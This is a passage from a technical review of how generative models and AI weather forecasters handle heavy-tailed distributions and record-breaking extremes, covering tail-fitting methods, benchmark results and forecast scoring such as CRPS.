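A large enough L can match any finite stretch of a heavy tail. Suppose a positive output exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1. If p is the probability that Gaussian noise lands at least as far from zero as z, the map f(z) = 1/√p produces exactly this output. The map gets steeper as the output grows, so matching the tail further out requires a larger L.

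| Output | Probability of a larger output | Slope of f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 14 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 206 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2,541 |

A training set of 10,000 examples will contain about one output above 100, so training does little to push the network's slope above 206. Suppose that, at best, the network matches f perfectly up to 100 and then continues in a straight line. Its outputs are then too small beyond 100, where the data run out. Its one-in-a-million output is 306 instead of 1,000, and the probability of an output above 1,000 is about 10^−16 instead of 10^−6.

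The theorem may hardly matter for risk measures that stay inside that edge. Engel, Lee and Stillman (2026), in *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport*, note that it matters little at the quantiles where firms measure risk, because a moderate L is enough there. Many operational quantities also have a physical limit. A blackout can't affect more households than the grid serves, so the distribution of blackout sizes can have a heavy tail only up to that number.

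Tam and Dunson (2025) are more pessimistic. In *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, they extend the limit to several widely used kinds of generator, including diffusion models, and stress that neither more data nor a larger network removes it. They are right about the far tail, but a larger L still moves the point where the model fails further out. For a diffusion model, their L is all the steps' stretching factors multiplied together. If each of 1,000 steps stretched distances by 1%, L would be about 21,000, which would allow a good match far beyond most records.

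Their experiments are more worrying than the theorem. They trained a diffusion model and several generative adversarial networks (GANs) on 10,000 points from a two-variable Cauchy distribution. The models reproduced the centre of the distribution but no outlying values. In a sample of that size, about 60 values of each variable should exceed 100 in absolute value, so the models evidently failed well inside the range of their training data.

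Heavy tails also take more data to learn. Yu and Yu (2026), in *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets*, worked out how quickly the squared error in an estimated score can fall as the number of examples n grows, at a fixed noise level. If the tail shrinks exponentially, the error falls roughly as 1/n, just as it does for lighter tails. If the chance of a point further than r from the centre falls as r^(−α), in d dimensions, the error falls roughly as

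n^(−α/(d + α)).

With α = 2 and ten variables, the rate is n^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as much data instead of twice as much. No method can guarantee a much better rate for every smooth distribution with such a tail, though a network could do better on data with a simpler structure.

### Heavy-tailed starting noise

The oldest of these remedies replaces the Gaussian noise. Huster and colleagues show that this works for piecewise linear networks because such a network is linear far from zero, so it scales and shifts the tail of the noise but keeps its exponent. They therefore estimate the exponent from the data and use input noise with the same exponent. To give each variable its own exponent, they raise the absolute value of each output to a power β, which divides the exponent by β.

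Jaini and colleagues fitted the exponent during training. They trained Real-NVP, a normalizing flow (a generator whose reversible steps let developers calculate the exact likelihood of any output), on data from a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with two variables. By their estimate, an event 100 times as rare was 42 times as large in the data, but only twice as large in the output of a flow with Gaussian noise. In the output of a flow with Student's t noise and a fitted exponent, it was 40 times as large. The true figure is 10, so the estimates are rough, but the difference between the two flows is clear.

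Heavy-tailed models can be hard to train because the Wasserstein distance, a common training loss, is infinite if the data have no finite mean. Huster and colleagues fix this by taking a root of each distance between points. *Robust Generative Learning with Lipschitz-Regularized α-Divergences Allows Minimal Assumptions on Target Distributions* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loss that stays finite for any data, as long as the generator's output has a finite mean.

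Networks learn poorly from extreme inputs even when the loss is finite. In *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, Hickling and Prangle (2024) trained a small network on an easy task, predicting the sum of one of its inputs and random noise. The noise had a variance of 1, so the best possible mean squared error was 1. The median error over five trials was 1.15 with 100 nearly Gaussian inputs and 336 with 100 Cauchy inputs.

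### A tail-changing output layer

Hickling and Prangle avoid this problem by feeding the network Gaussian noise and stretching the tail at the very end. If the network produces z, and p is again the chance that standard Gaussian noise lands at least that far from zero, the last layer gives

R(z) = ±(p^(−λ) − 1)/λ,

with the same sign as z, followed by a change of scale and location. A standard Gaussian z gives a power law with exponent 1/λ. With λ = 0.5, an input of 3.9 becomes roughly 200 and an input of 4.9 becomes roughly 2,000. No Lipschitz map can keep growing at this pace.

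On artificial data with 50 variables and Cauchy-like tails, the new layer fitted slightly better than the best method with heavy-tailed noise. Its advantage was much larger with even heavier tails. In both cases, the ordinary flow failed to converge in at least one of ten repeats. When the tails were nearly Gaussian, all methods did equally well. On stock returns, the new layer's gain over methods with heavy-tailed noise was small, and estimating λ first and keeping it fixed while training the rest helped.

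Fixing λ doesn't fully determine the tail, though. Hickling and Prangle prove that if the network's output has standard deviation σ, the tail exponent becomes 1/(λσ²). If σ is 1.2 instead of 1, an exponent of 2 falls to about 1.4.

### Training on logarithms

Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, changes the data instead of the network. Before training, each heavy-tailed value x becomes

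φ(x) = sign(x) · log(1 + |x|),

so 100 becomes 4.6 and 10,000 becomes 9.2. An ordinary flow-matching model learns the converted data, and the software converts each generated value y back with sign(y) · (e^|y| − 1). If P(X > x) falls as x^(−α), then

P(φ(X) > y) = P(X > e^y − 1) ≈ e^(−αy),

which is an exponential tail. The method needs only a rough estimate of α, because it converts every variable with an estimated exponent below 4 in the same way and leaves the rest alone.

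Flow matching trains a model on mixtures of data and noise. If the data have a tail exponent of α, a mixture that gives them a weight of w has a tail exponent of α/w in the original units, so an exponent of 2 becomes 4 when w is 1/2. The tail gets lighter as the data's weight falls, which Pachebat calls "tail annealing".

The method avoids the theorem's limit because the final exponential, whose slope has no upper limit, is outside the network. In the earlier example, the slopes the network needs fall from 14, 206 and 2,541 to 1.3, 2.0 and 2.5. If the network again matched the data up to 100 and then continued in a straight line, this time on the log scale, its one-in-a-million output would be about 780, much closer to the true value of 1,000 than the earlier 306.

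This only partly solves the problem, however. The network still turns Gaussian noise into output with a tail no heavier than Gaussian, while the converted data have an exponential tail. Converting back therefore gives at most something like a log-normal tail, which counts as heavy but eventually becomes thinner than any power law. Huster and colleagues found that a generator of this type beat one with Gaussian tails but still produced too few extremes. Hickling and Prangle prove a similar limit for a related method, which nevertheless did well in their tests. They suggest this is because log-normal and power-law tails look alike over moderate ranges.

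Pachebat's benchmark has 144 configurations of artificial data. They combine three families of dependence, each at three strengths, with four dataset sizes from 10 to 100 variables and four tail exponents from 1.5 to 2.5. In each configuration, 70% of the variables have power-law tails and the rest are Gaussian. Each method was trained on 10,000 examples and repeated 20 times per configuration, for a total of 2,880 runs.

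The table shows median errors for two of the three families. The CVaR is at the 99% level and covers only the power-law variables. The joint score measures how well the model reproduces which variables are large together in the most extreme cases, and lower is better.

| Method | CVaR error, 10 variables | CVaR error, 100 variables | Joint score, 10 variables | Joint score, 100 variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
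| Training on logarithms | 22.8% | 27.0% | 0.098 | 0.049 |
| Output layer, λ learned | 49.4% | 68.0% | 0.121 | 0.040 |
| Output layer, λ fixed first | 88.0% | 81.7% | 0.148 | 0.040 |
| Heavy-tailed noise | 41.5% | 70.5% | 0.167 | 0.098 |

Training on logarithms was also the most stable method, with no severe failures in 2,880 runs. Pachebat counts a run as a severe failure if the Wasserstein distance from the true distribution exceeds 1,000, which is a very lenient threshold because typical distances were below 1. With a threshold of 1, the method failed in 14% of runs with 10 variables and an exponent of 1.5, while heavy-tailed noise failed in 8%. With 100 variables and the same exponent, it failed in 2% of runs, compared with 46% to 59% for the other methods in the table.

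These results don't show how much of the gain comes from the logarithm. The competing methods are normalizing flows, and the benchmark doesn't include flow matching without the logarithm, so flow matching itself may explain part of the advantage. The risk measures stop at the 99.9th percentile, which ten of the 10,000 training examples exceed. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model fits the tail in its training data, and hardly tests extrapolation.

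The method's advantage disappears when tails are lighter. On daily returns of five industry portfolios, which have a tail exponent of about 3.7, heavy-tailed noise did slightly better than the method. On 275 individual stocks, every method did poorly.

### Jumping to the extremes

Engel and colleagues at the company Simudyne use a discontinuous map from noise to output. Their method, semi-discrete optimal transport, divides the space of noise into cells, one for each of the N training examples, and adjusts the borders until each cell holds exactly 1/N of the probability. Noise in a cell maps to that cell's example, or to a blend of it with a similar neighbouring one. Crossing a border can change the output abruptly, so the map reaches an extreme example without a steep slope.

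They tested it on artificial returns that are tiny on most days but occasionally jump. An ordinary generator has to be very steep between the quiet days and the jumps. The researchers increased the steepness required by making the jumps rarer and larger. The table shows how often each generator produced values more than four standard deviations from zero, relative to the true rate.

| Generator | Mildest data | Most extreme data |
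| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal transport | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Flow matching | 1.08 | 2.76 |
| Diffusion model | 1.04 | 35.0 |
| GAN | 0.44 | 6.80 |
| OT-Flow, a continuous flow | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Resampling the training data | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the mildest data, ordinary flow matching and diffusion were more accurate than optimal transport. On the most extreme data, the diffusion model produced 35 times too many large values. This suggests that standard generators don't always smooth extremes away. A Lipschitz map with a very large L still produces a Gaussian tail eventually, but that tail can be so wide that it puts far too much probability at four standard deviations.

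Simply resampling the training data gave the most accurate rates. Optimal transport adds variety and avoids the Lipschitz limit by blending examples, but a blend of two values can't exceed the larger one, so it can't produce anything more extreme than the training data.

No model architecture can make up for a change in the data distribution after training. When Engel and colleagues trained on real stock returns from 1962 to 2004 and tested on 2005 to 2026, the error in CVaR for the worst 1% ranged from 38% to 82% across the methods. Resampling, which copies the training distribution exactly, had an error of 51%.

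### What the right tail for each variable leaves open

A model with a power-law tail extrapolates beyond the record, but how far depends on an uncertain exponent. If the true exponent is 2 and an analyst estimates it from the 100 largest values, the typical error is about 0.2. An estimate of 2.4 makes the one-in-a-million value 46 times the one-in-100 value, while an estimate of 1.6 makes it 316 times. The exponent may also vary with conditions, for instance if repair times have a heavier tail in storms. Hickling and Prangle tried letting λ depend on the other variables, but found this harder to train and left it for later work.

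Giving each variable a heavy tail doesn't ensure that the right variables become extreme together. Hickling and Prangle acknowledge that their method makes no explicit provision for this tail dependence. Taking logarithms doesn't change it, since it depends only on ranks. With either approach, the network has to learn tail dependence from the data.

A network with bounded slopes can still produce outputs that are extreme together. Suppose z₁, z₂ and z₃ are independent noise inputs, X is the larger of z₁ and z₂, and Y is the larger of z₁ and z₃. A network can easily compute both maximums. When X is extreme, z₁ is the cause about half the time, and then Y is extreme too, so the tail-dependence coefficient is 1/2. The shared input works like a cold snap that hits two power plants. But the network will learn to share inputs this way only if the training data contain enough joint extremes.

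The tests so far reveal little about whether networks learn tail dependence. In Pachebat's benchmark, training on logarithms had by far the lowest CVaR errors with 100 variables, but the output layer had the better joint score. That score pools data with and without tail dependence, so it doesn't show whether a model missed real joint extremes or produced false ones. The artificial returns in the optimal-transport study were independent, so the study didn't test joint extremes.

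A grid operator who chose a generative model by how well it matched the tail of each plant's outages could therefore pick the wrong one. Comparing the CVaR of total lost capacity in the generated scenarios with that in the historical record would be better, because the total depends on both the individual tails and how often the plants fail together.

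## Do AI weather models fail on record-breaking events?

AI weather models that give a single best forecast tend to understate record heat, cold and wind. Models that forecast probabilities have predicted record heat better than the leading physics-based system. Much of the failure that researchers reported in April 2026 therefore seems to come from the type of forecast and how it was scored. Weather unlike anything in the training data is a separate problem. The only experiment covered here that isolated it tested an older model, which failed.

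Weather forecasting is the best-measured test of whether training leaves AI models poor at predicting rare events, because the data cover the whole planet and there are strong physics-based models to compare against. These solve equations for the motion of the air, which still hold on record-breaking days. An AI weather model learns from about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere some 6 to 24 hours ahead, and repeats this step to forecast further. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that combines observations with an older version of the centre's physics-based model.

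### Hiding the strongest cyclones

Researchers can test whether a model can extrapolate by removing the strongest events from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From the data for 1979–2015, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above on a five-category scale.

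A model trained without strong cyclones might do badly just because it had less data. To check for this, the researchers made a second training set of the same size by deleting only moments without strong cyclones. A third set left out strong cyclones in the western Pacific, a fourth left them out in the North Atlantic, and a fifth was complete. The researchers trained five models on each set, each from a different random start, and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

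The winds of Hurricane Lee, one of those storms, rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours in September 2023. Almost all forecasts from models trained with strong cyclones had its pressure falling below 970 hPa, the Category 5 threshold in ERA5, but about a day late. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly recover, with pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. When the researchers started the forecasts later, with the storms already stronger than any in the reduced training set, these models again predicted weakening. A few of their forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulated weather had become unstable and was about to break down.

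A user could not have told from the usual scores that anything was wrong, because the models trained without strong cyclones were about as good as the others on global weather, cyclone paths, and Category 1 and 2 storms.

Models trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean did much better there than models trained without any strong cyclones. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as those trained on complete data. So the models could transfer some of what they had learned from one ocean to another, but not from storms outside the tropics, even though the reduced data contained plenty of those with pressures below 988 hPa. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water, and their winds are strongest near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from temperature contrasts,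 and very low pressure there often comes without strong winds. Having an event that works the same way in the training data seems to matter more than having a value as extreme as the one to be forecast.

Wind and pressure should be in balance near a cyclone's centre, but they were not in the forecasts from the models that failed. This was equally true of the models that forecast the storms well, so a failure to learn this physics can't explain the difference.

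The experiment covers one type of event and one model, which gives a single forecast rather than probabilities. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the problem because they learn in much the same way. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes three of the same researchers, still lists the problem among the known failures of AI weather models.

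### The records of 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for real events instead of creating artificial gaps. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into about 244,000 cells and counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any in the 1979–2017 data for that cell and calendar month. A mild January afternoon can therefore be a heat record. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate events is far smaller, because one heat wave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

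The study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all days, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES for wind at nearly all lead times, and GraphCast and FuXi also had smaller errors for temperature at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all three, with the largest advantage at short lead times. The AI models also forecast too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the old record. This pattern was much weaker in HRES. The results for 2018 were similar.

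Zhang and colleagues concluded from this that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They expected AI models that forecast probabilities to have the same problem, because those models learn from the same historical data.

A lack of exposure to record temperatures is very unlikely to explain GraphCast's poor results in the study. Its developers had fine-tuned the operational version on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, and it still did worse than HRES on the 2020 records.

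### The forecaster's dilemma

GraphCast and similar models minimise squared error or something close to it, so they forecast roughly the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40°C and, given everything anyone can know in advance, tomorrow's temperature has a normal distribution with a mean of 41°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. The best single forecast is 41°C, which is right on average over many such days. But if a researcher keeps only the days that turned out hot, the forecast will be too low on average.

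| Days kept | Share of all days | Average temperature (°C) | Average shortfall of the forecast (°C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 41.0 | 0 |
| Above 40°C (record broken) | 84% | 41.3 | 0.3 |
| Above 41°C | 50% | 41.8 | 0.8 |
| Above 42°C | 16% | 42.5 | 1.5 |
| Above 43°C | 2% | 43.4 | 2.4 |

The shortfall grows steadily with the margin, much as it did for the AI models, although this forecaster knows the true distribution and has no cap. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove that this happens for any distribution. If μ is the mean of the outcome Z, given the information available, then

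μ − E[Z | Z > u] < 0

for every threshold u that keeps some outcomes and discards others, and raising u can never shrink the shortfall. Growing underprediction is therefore not evidence of a cap, though it doesn't rule one out either.

Scoring only the extreme days also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who said 42.5°C every time would have a root mean squared error of 1.8°C over all days, compared with 1.0°C for the honest forecast of 41°C. On the days above 42°C, the exaggerated forecast would have an error of 0.4°C, compared with 1.6°C for the honest one. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster whom the public judges only after disasters does best by always predicting disaster.

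HRES is a single run of the physics-based model, so it represents one possible future rather than the mean, and it can overshoot. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this makes it the wrong benchmark for a model that forecasts the mean. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. For heat records set in 2022, HRES predicted higher temperatures than the ensemble average in more than 80% of cases, and its errors were much smaller than the average's. The ensemble uses the same equations as HRES, so a forecast can do worse than HRES on records without having any special difficulty in extrapolating.

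This argument is good but incomplete. A forecaster who picked one temperature at random from the distribution above would underestimate the hot days by as much, on average, as the mean does, and the randomness would add to the error. On days above 42°C, the typical error would be 1.9°C, compared with 1.6°C for the mean. So being a single run can't explain why HRES did better. Either HRES contained information that the mean forecasts lacked, perhaps because of its finer grid, or something else in the comparison favoured it.

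Zhang and colleagues checked for the dilemma by repeating the comparison using only cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. This avoids selecting cases by their outcomes. HRES still had smaller errors, although on far fewer cases. It also did better when they counted false alarms along with missed records. The dilemma can explain why the AI models' errors grew with the margin, but it doesn't explain all their results.

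### Which data count as the truth?

Researchers usually treat either ERA5 or the HRES analysis as the ground truth, because nobody measures the temperature in every cell of a global grid. The HRES analysis is ECMWF's best estimate of the current weather, from which HRES starts its forecasts, and it has a finer grid than ERA5. In 2022, measured against the same historical thresholds, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the HRES analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The two datasets differ most over mountains and coasts.

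In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice by scoring the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against its own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the test for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table gives typical errors in forecasts made two days ahead, for records that ERA5 contains.

| Model | Heat, scored on ERA5 (°C) | Heat, scored on HRES analysis (°C) | Wind, scored on ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, scored on HRES analysis (m/s) |
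| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For record heat, HRES is far better than the AI models when all are scored against HRES's own analysis, and far worse when all are scored against ERA5. The same is true for record cold. The usual practice is to score each model against its own dataset, which gives 0.87 for HRES and about 1.4 for the AI models. This comparison is uneven because the records are also selected using ERA5. The AI models are therefore scored against values chosen for being extreme, while HRES is scored against a different dataset in which the same moments are often less extreme.

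The result for records that both models forecast also depends on the dataset. In the rerun, for heat records that both had forecast, GraphCast had a smaller typical error than HRES on ERA5 (1.07°C versus 1.31°C). On the HRES analysis, GraphCast's error was larger (1.09°C versus 0.90°C).

The results differ for wind, where HRES has the smallest error on observed records regardless of which dataset is used to select the records or to measure the error. Its lead disappears on jointly forecast records, where the AI models do better on ERA5 and the results on the HRES analysis are mixed. Even so, the AI models' weakness on wind records is now the best supported of the weaknesses reported in April.

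### Scoring a forecast of probabilities

A forecaster who gives probabilities does not have to choose between 41°C and 43°C. The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and x is the temperature that occurs. 1{x ≤ z} is 0 for values of z below x and 1 from x upwards, as F(z) would be for a perfect forecast. The score adds up the squared difference between F(z) and 1{x ≤ z} over all temperatures, so lower is better. For a forecast that gives a single temperature with certainty, the score equals the absolute error. If the outcome is 43°C, a forecast of exactly 41°C scores 2.0, while the normal distribution centred on 41°C scores 1.45 because it gave some probability to hotter outcomes.

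The CRPS is a proper score, which means a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. But averaged over a year, it mostly reflects ordinary days. The threshold-weighted CRPS starts the integral at a chosen threshold, here the record of 40°C, and leaves out lower temperatures. Researchers still apply it to every day, including days when no record is broken. The table compares three forecasts, each with a standard deviation of 1°C.

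| Forecast centred on | Score if the outcome is 43°C | Score if the outcome is 38°C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 39°C | 2.84 | 0.01 |
| 41°C | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| 43°C | 0.23 | 2.44 |

The hottest forecast would be best if only the record-breaking days counted, but the other days count too, so it is penalised for false alarms. Suppose such conditions lead to 43°C on some days and 38°C on the rest. The forecast centred on 43°C is then the best of the three only if more than about 60% of days reach 43°C, and the coolest forecast is best if fewer than about 30% do.

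*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026) used this score to compare GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES on more equal terms. The study converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities by the same method, based on what had happened when the model forecast similar values. If a model forecasts 38°C whenever the temperature will reach 40°C, this correction makes its forecasts useful again. After the correction, GraphCast scored better than HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time. Its forecasts evidently contained information about extremes even where the forecast values were too mild.

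The researchers call the result "potential" skill because they fitted the correction to the same data they used for the test. An operator could not do this for a record that has yet to happen. When the method is fitted to past data, it gives probability only to values that have already occurred, so it always puts the chance of a new record at zero.

Biegert and colleagues also describe a parallel study of the 2022 records, co-authored by Zhang. When the researchers scored only observed records, HRES outperformed the AI models. With the correction and the threshold-weighted score, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while HRES's were mostly false alarms.

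### AI ensembles on record heat

Two papers in October 2026 compared AI models that produce ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble, so that both sides gave the same kind of forecast. For heat over land in 2022, Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2, which was trained on the CRPS, and WeatherGen, the operational version of the diffusion model GenCast. They also included a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since most weather services correct their raw forecasts.

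The Brier score in the table is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. It is a proper score and covers all days.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Observed records per forecast record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECMWF | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
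| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

In about two of every five record cases, no member of the raw ECMWF ensemble was as hot as the observed temperature. For example, in London on 19 July 2022, the observed temperature was above all 50 members even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles still gave it a substantial probability.

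Scores that cover only records, such as the share of records above every member, can reward an ensemble that runs too hot, because it would miss very few. The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed as few as WeatherNext 2 partly because it forecast records almost 40% more often than they occurred. The AI models also score better in the last two columns, which don't have this problem.

WeatherGen is a generative model trained to remove noise, a standard objective, and it forecast heat records about 5% more often than they occurred. The claim by Dai and colleagues that standard generative objectives smooth away rare structures therefore does not hold here, because smoothing would have led the model to forecast too few records.

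These scores use the HRES analysis as the truth. When ERA5 is used instead, the AI ensembles' lead shrinks, and the ECMWF ensemble has the better Brier score for records at midnight Greenwich time, though not at noon. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 is clearly the best when scored against ERA5 but the worst against the HRES analysis. Because the ranking depends on the reference dataset, Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%.

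All of these systems also missed many station records. Between 50% and 52% of the records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF's ensemble. This may partly be because the temperature at a single station can be much higher than the average over a grid cell about 28 km wide. The study also covers only one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid.

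### Deeper records, cold and wind

A model might forecast well when a record is broken by a tenth of a degree but fail when it is broken by five degrees. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how far each event went beyond the old record, in units of the local monthly extreme's usual year-to-year variation. They compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's for heat, cold and wind in 2022, using ERA5 as the truth. For heat two days ahead, the AI models' threshold-weighted scores were 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's at the old record and 55% to 62% better at two units beyond it.

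It would be natural to conclude that AI models are at their best in the most extreme heat, but the evidence doesn't support that. Most of the gain came from days without a record. For WeatherNext 2 at the old record, such days supplied about 99% of it. At a depth of two units, the ECMWF ensemble forecast records about eight times as often as they occurred, so the AI models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases reached that depth, probably from a handful of heat waves. When the researchers scored the full forecast on those 28 alone, WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse than ECMWF's ensemble. (The forecaster's dilemma applies to that figure too, so it is not proof of a failure.)

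False alarms are expensive, so a model's ability to avoid them is useful. But that ability gives an operator little evidence about whether the model will forecast the next extreme heat wave.

Some of ECMWF's false alarms may also arise because the thresholds come from ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of the current ECMWF model. A forecast can therefore cross an ERA5 threshold without being unusual in the model's own climate. This mismatch may be why the raw ensemble predicted too few records in one study and far too many deep ones in the other.

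The results for cold are better evidence of skill on the events themselves. On the 203 cases at a depth of two units, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted score was 0.38, about half of ECMWF's 0.74 (lower is better). WeatherNext 2 did slightly worse on the other days, but its improvement on these cases greatly outweighed that.

For wind forecasts two days ahead, three of the four AI models were 16% to 19% better than ECMWF's ensemble at the old record. But ten days ahead and two units beyond the record, two of those three were about 5% worse. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead at every lead time and margin beyond the record, while the fourth model, a small version of GenCast, was worse at all of them. HRES also kept its lead on observed wind records, so forecasters have the most reason to keep using a physics-based model for wind.

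### The cyclones of 2025

AI models have distinct strengths and weaknesses in forecasting tropical cyclones, which combine extreme wind with very low pressure. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) covers 178 cyclones from 2021–2023 and 2025. For 2025, it compares ECMWF's ensemble with GenCast and with FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, scoring each ensemble by how much probability it gave to the storm's actual path. FGN did better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored, and GenCast did for 78%.

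Both AI models still underestimated the peak winds, with a larger error than the ECMWF ensemble's, and the spread of their ensembles was not fully reliable. This looks more like the smoothing that Dai and colleagues describe, but the training data may also contribute. ERA5 itself understates cyclone winds, so a model that reproduces it accurately will understate them too. Developers trained both models mainly on ERA5 and then fine-tuned them on the finer HRES analysis, but the models' wind speeds remained close to ERA5's.

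The models learned that low pressure and strong wind go together. The rank correlation between pressure and wind speed was −0.83 in FGN's storms and −0.84 in GenCast's, compared with −0.88 in the HRES analysis. FGN's result is surprising because its training scored each variable at each location separately. These correlations are encouraging for planners who need forecasts of joint extremes, although a correlation over all storms may hide errors in the few worst ones.

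The study covers only storms that occurred and reached hurricane strength, so it can't show how often the models predict cyclones that never form. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases for all kinds of weather models, checks for false alarms by including marginal events alongside its heat waves, freezes and severe storms, which exposes models that always predict the worst. The benchmark also uses ground measurements where possible, but so far it scores only single forecasts, the kind of comparison that caused the original problem.

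### Local records and unprecedented events

The October papers show that AI ensembles can forecast weather beyond the local record, but this is easier than it sounds because global models also learn from weather elsewhere. Britain first reached 40°C in July 2022, but ERA5 contains many 40°C afternoons in other countries. Many models also put temperatures on a single worldwide scale before training, so a British record may be an ordinary input value. GraphCast's good forecast of Dubai's record rainfall in 2024, which Zhang and colleagues mention, could also come from learning from similar events elsewhere.

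This agrees with the cyclone experiment, in which the models could forecast strong cyclones in one ocean after training on strong cyclones in another, but not after training only on weak ones. The 2025 results don't contradict that experiment, because FGN and GenCast were trained on many strong cyclones. To test whether probabilistic training also helps with events more extreme than any in the training data, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with an ensemble model trained without the strongest storms. Wessel and colleagues suggest work of this kind and say that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

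Probabilities may not be enough, because a model trained on no tropical pressures below 988 hPa has no data from which to learn how likely 960 hPa is, whatever its training objective. Heat may be easier to extrapolate than cyclones, since a slightly hotter heat wave works much like earlier ones, while rapidly intensifying cyclones behave differently from other cyclones.

Most operational AI can learn less from other regions than a weather model can. A model of Texas electricity demand can't learn how −25°C would affect Houston from data on Winnipeg, because Winnipeg's homes are built for such cold. The success of AI ensembles in predicting record-breaking local weather is therefore weak evidence that a demand or outage model trained on one region will perform well during a record-breaking event there.

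Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models side by side, and the reply to their paper does not undermine this advice. They found that the AI models tended to make errors on the same records, probably because the models had learned from the same data. An operator who already uses one AI forecast will therefore get a more independent second forecast from a physics-based model than from another AI model, even if the physics-based model is less accurate on average.

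## How can rare scenarios be generated on purpose?

A planner who wants rare scenarios can run a simulator for a very long time or steer it towards the rare event. Steering takes far less computation, and software that records how strongly it steered the simulation can also estimate the event's probability. That estimate applies to the simulator, and the real-world probability may be quite different.

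### The cost of waiting

Suppose an event occurs with probability p in each run of a simulator, and a planner estimates p by the share of N runs in which it occurred. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative variance of this estimate as

(1 − p)/(Np).

When the probability p of a rare event is estimated from N independent simulation runs, the squared relative error is about 1/(Np). For a typical error of 10%, this has to equal 0.01, so N is about 100/p. A one-in-a-million event therefore takes about 100 million runs, of which about 100 contain the event. At one minute per run, a single processor would need about 190 years.

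### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the planner simulates an altered world in which the event is common and then corrects for the alteration. If an outcome x has probability p(x) in the original model and q(x) in the altered one, a run that ends in x gets the weight p(x)/q(x). Runs without the event count as zero. The average over all runs then estimates the event's original probability, because

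Σ q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x),

where both sums cover the outcomes in which the event occurs.

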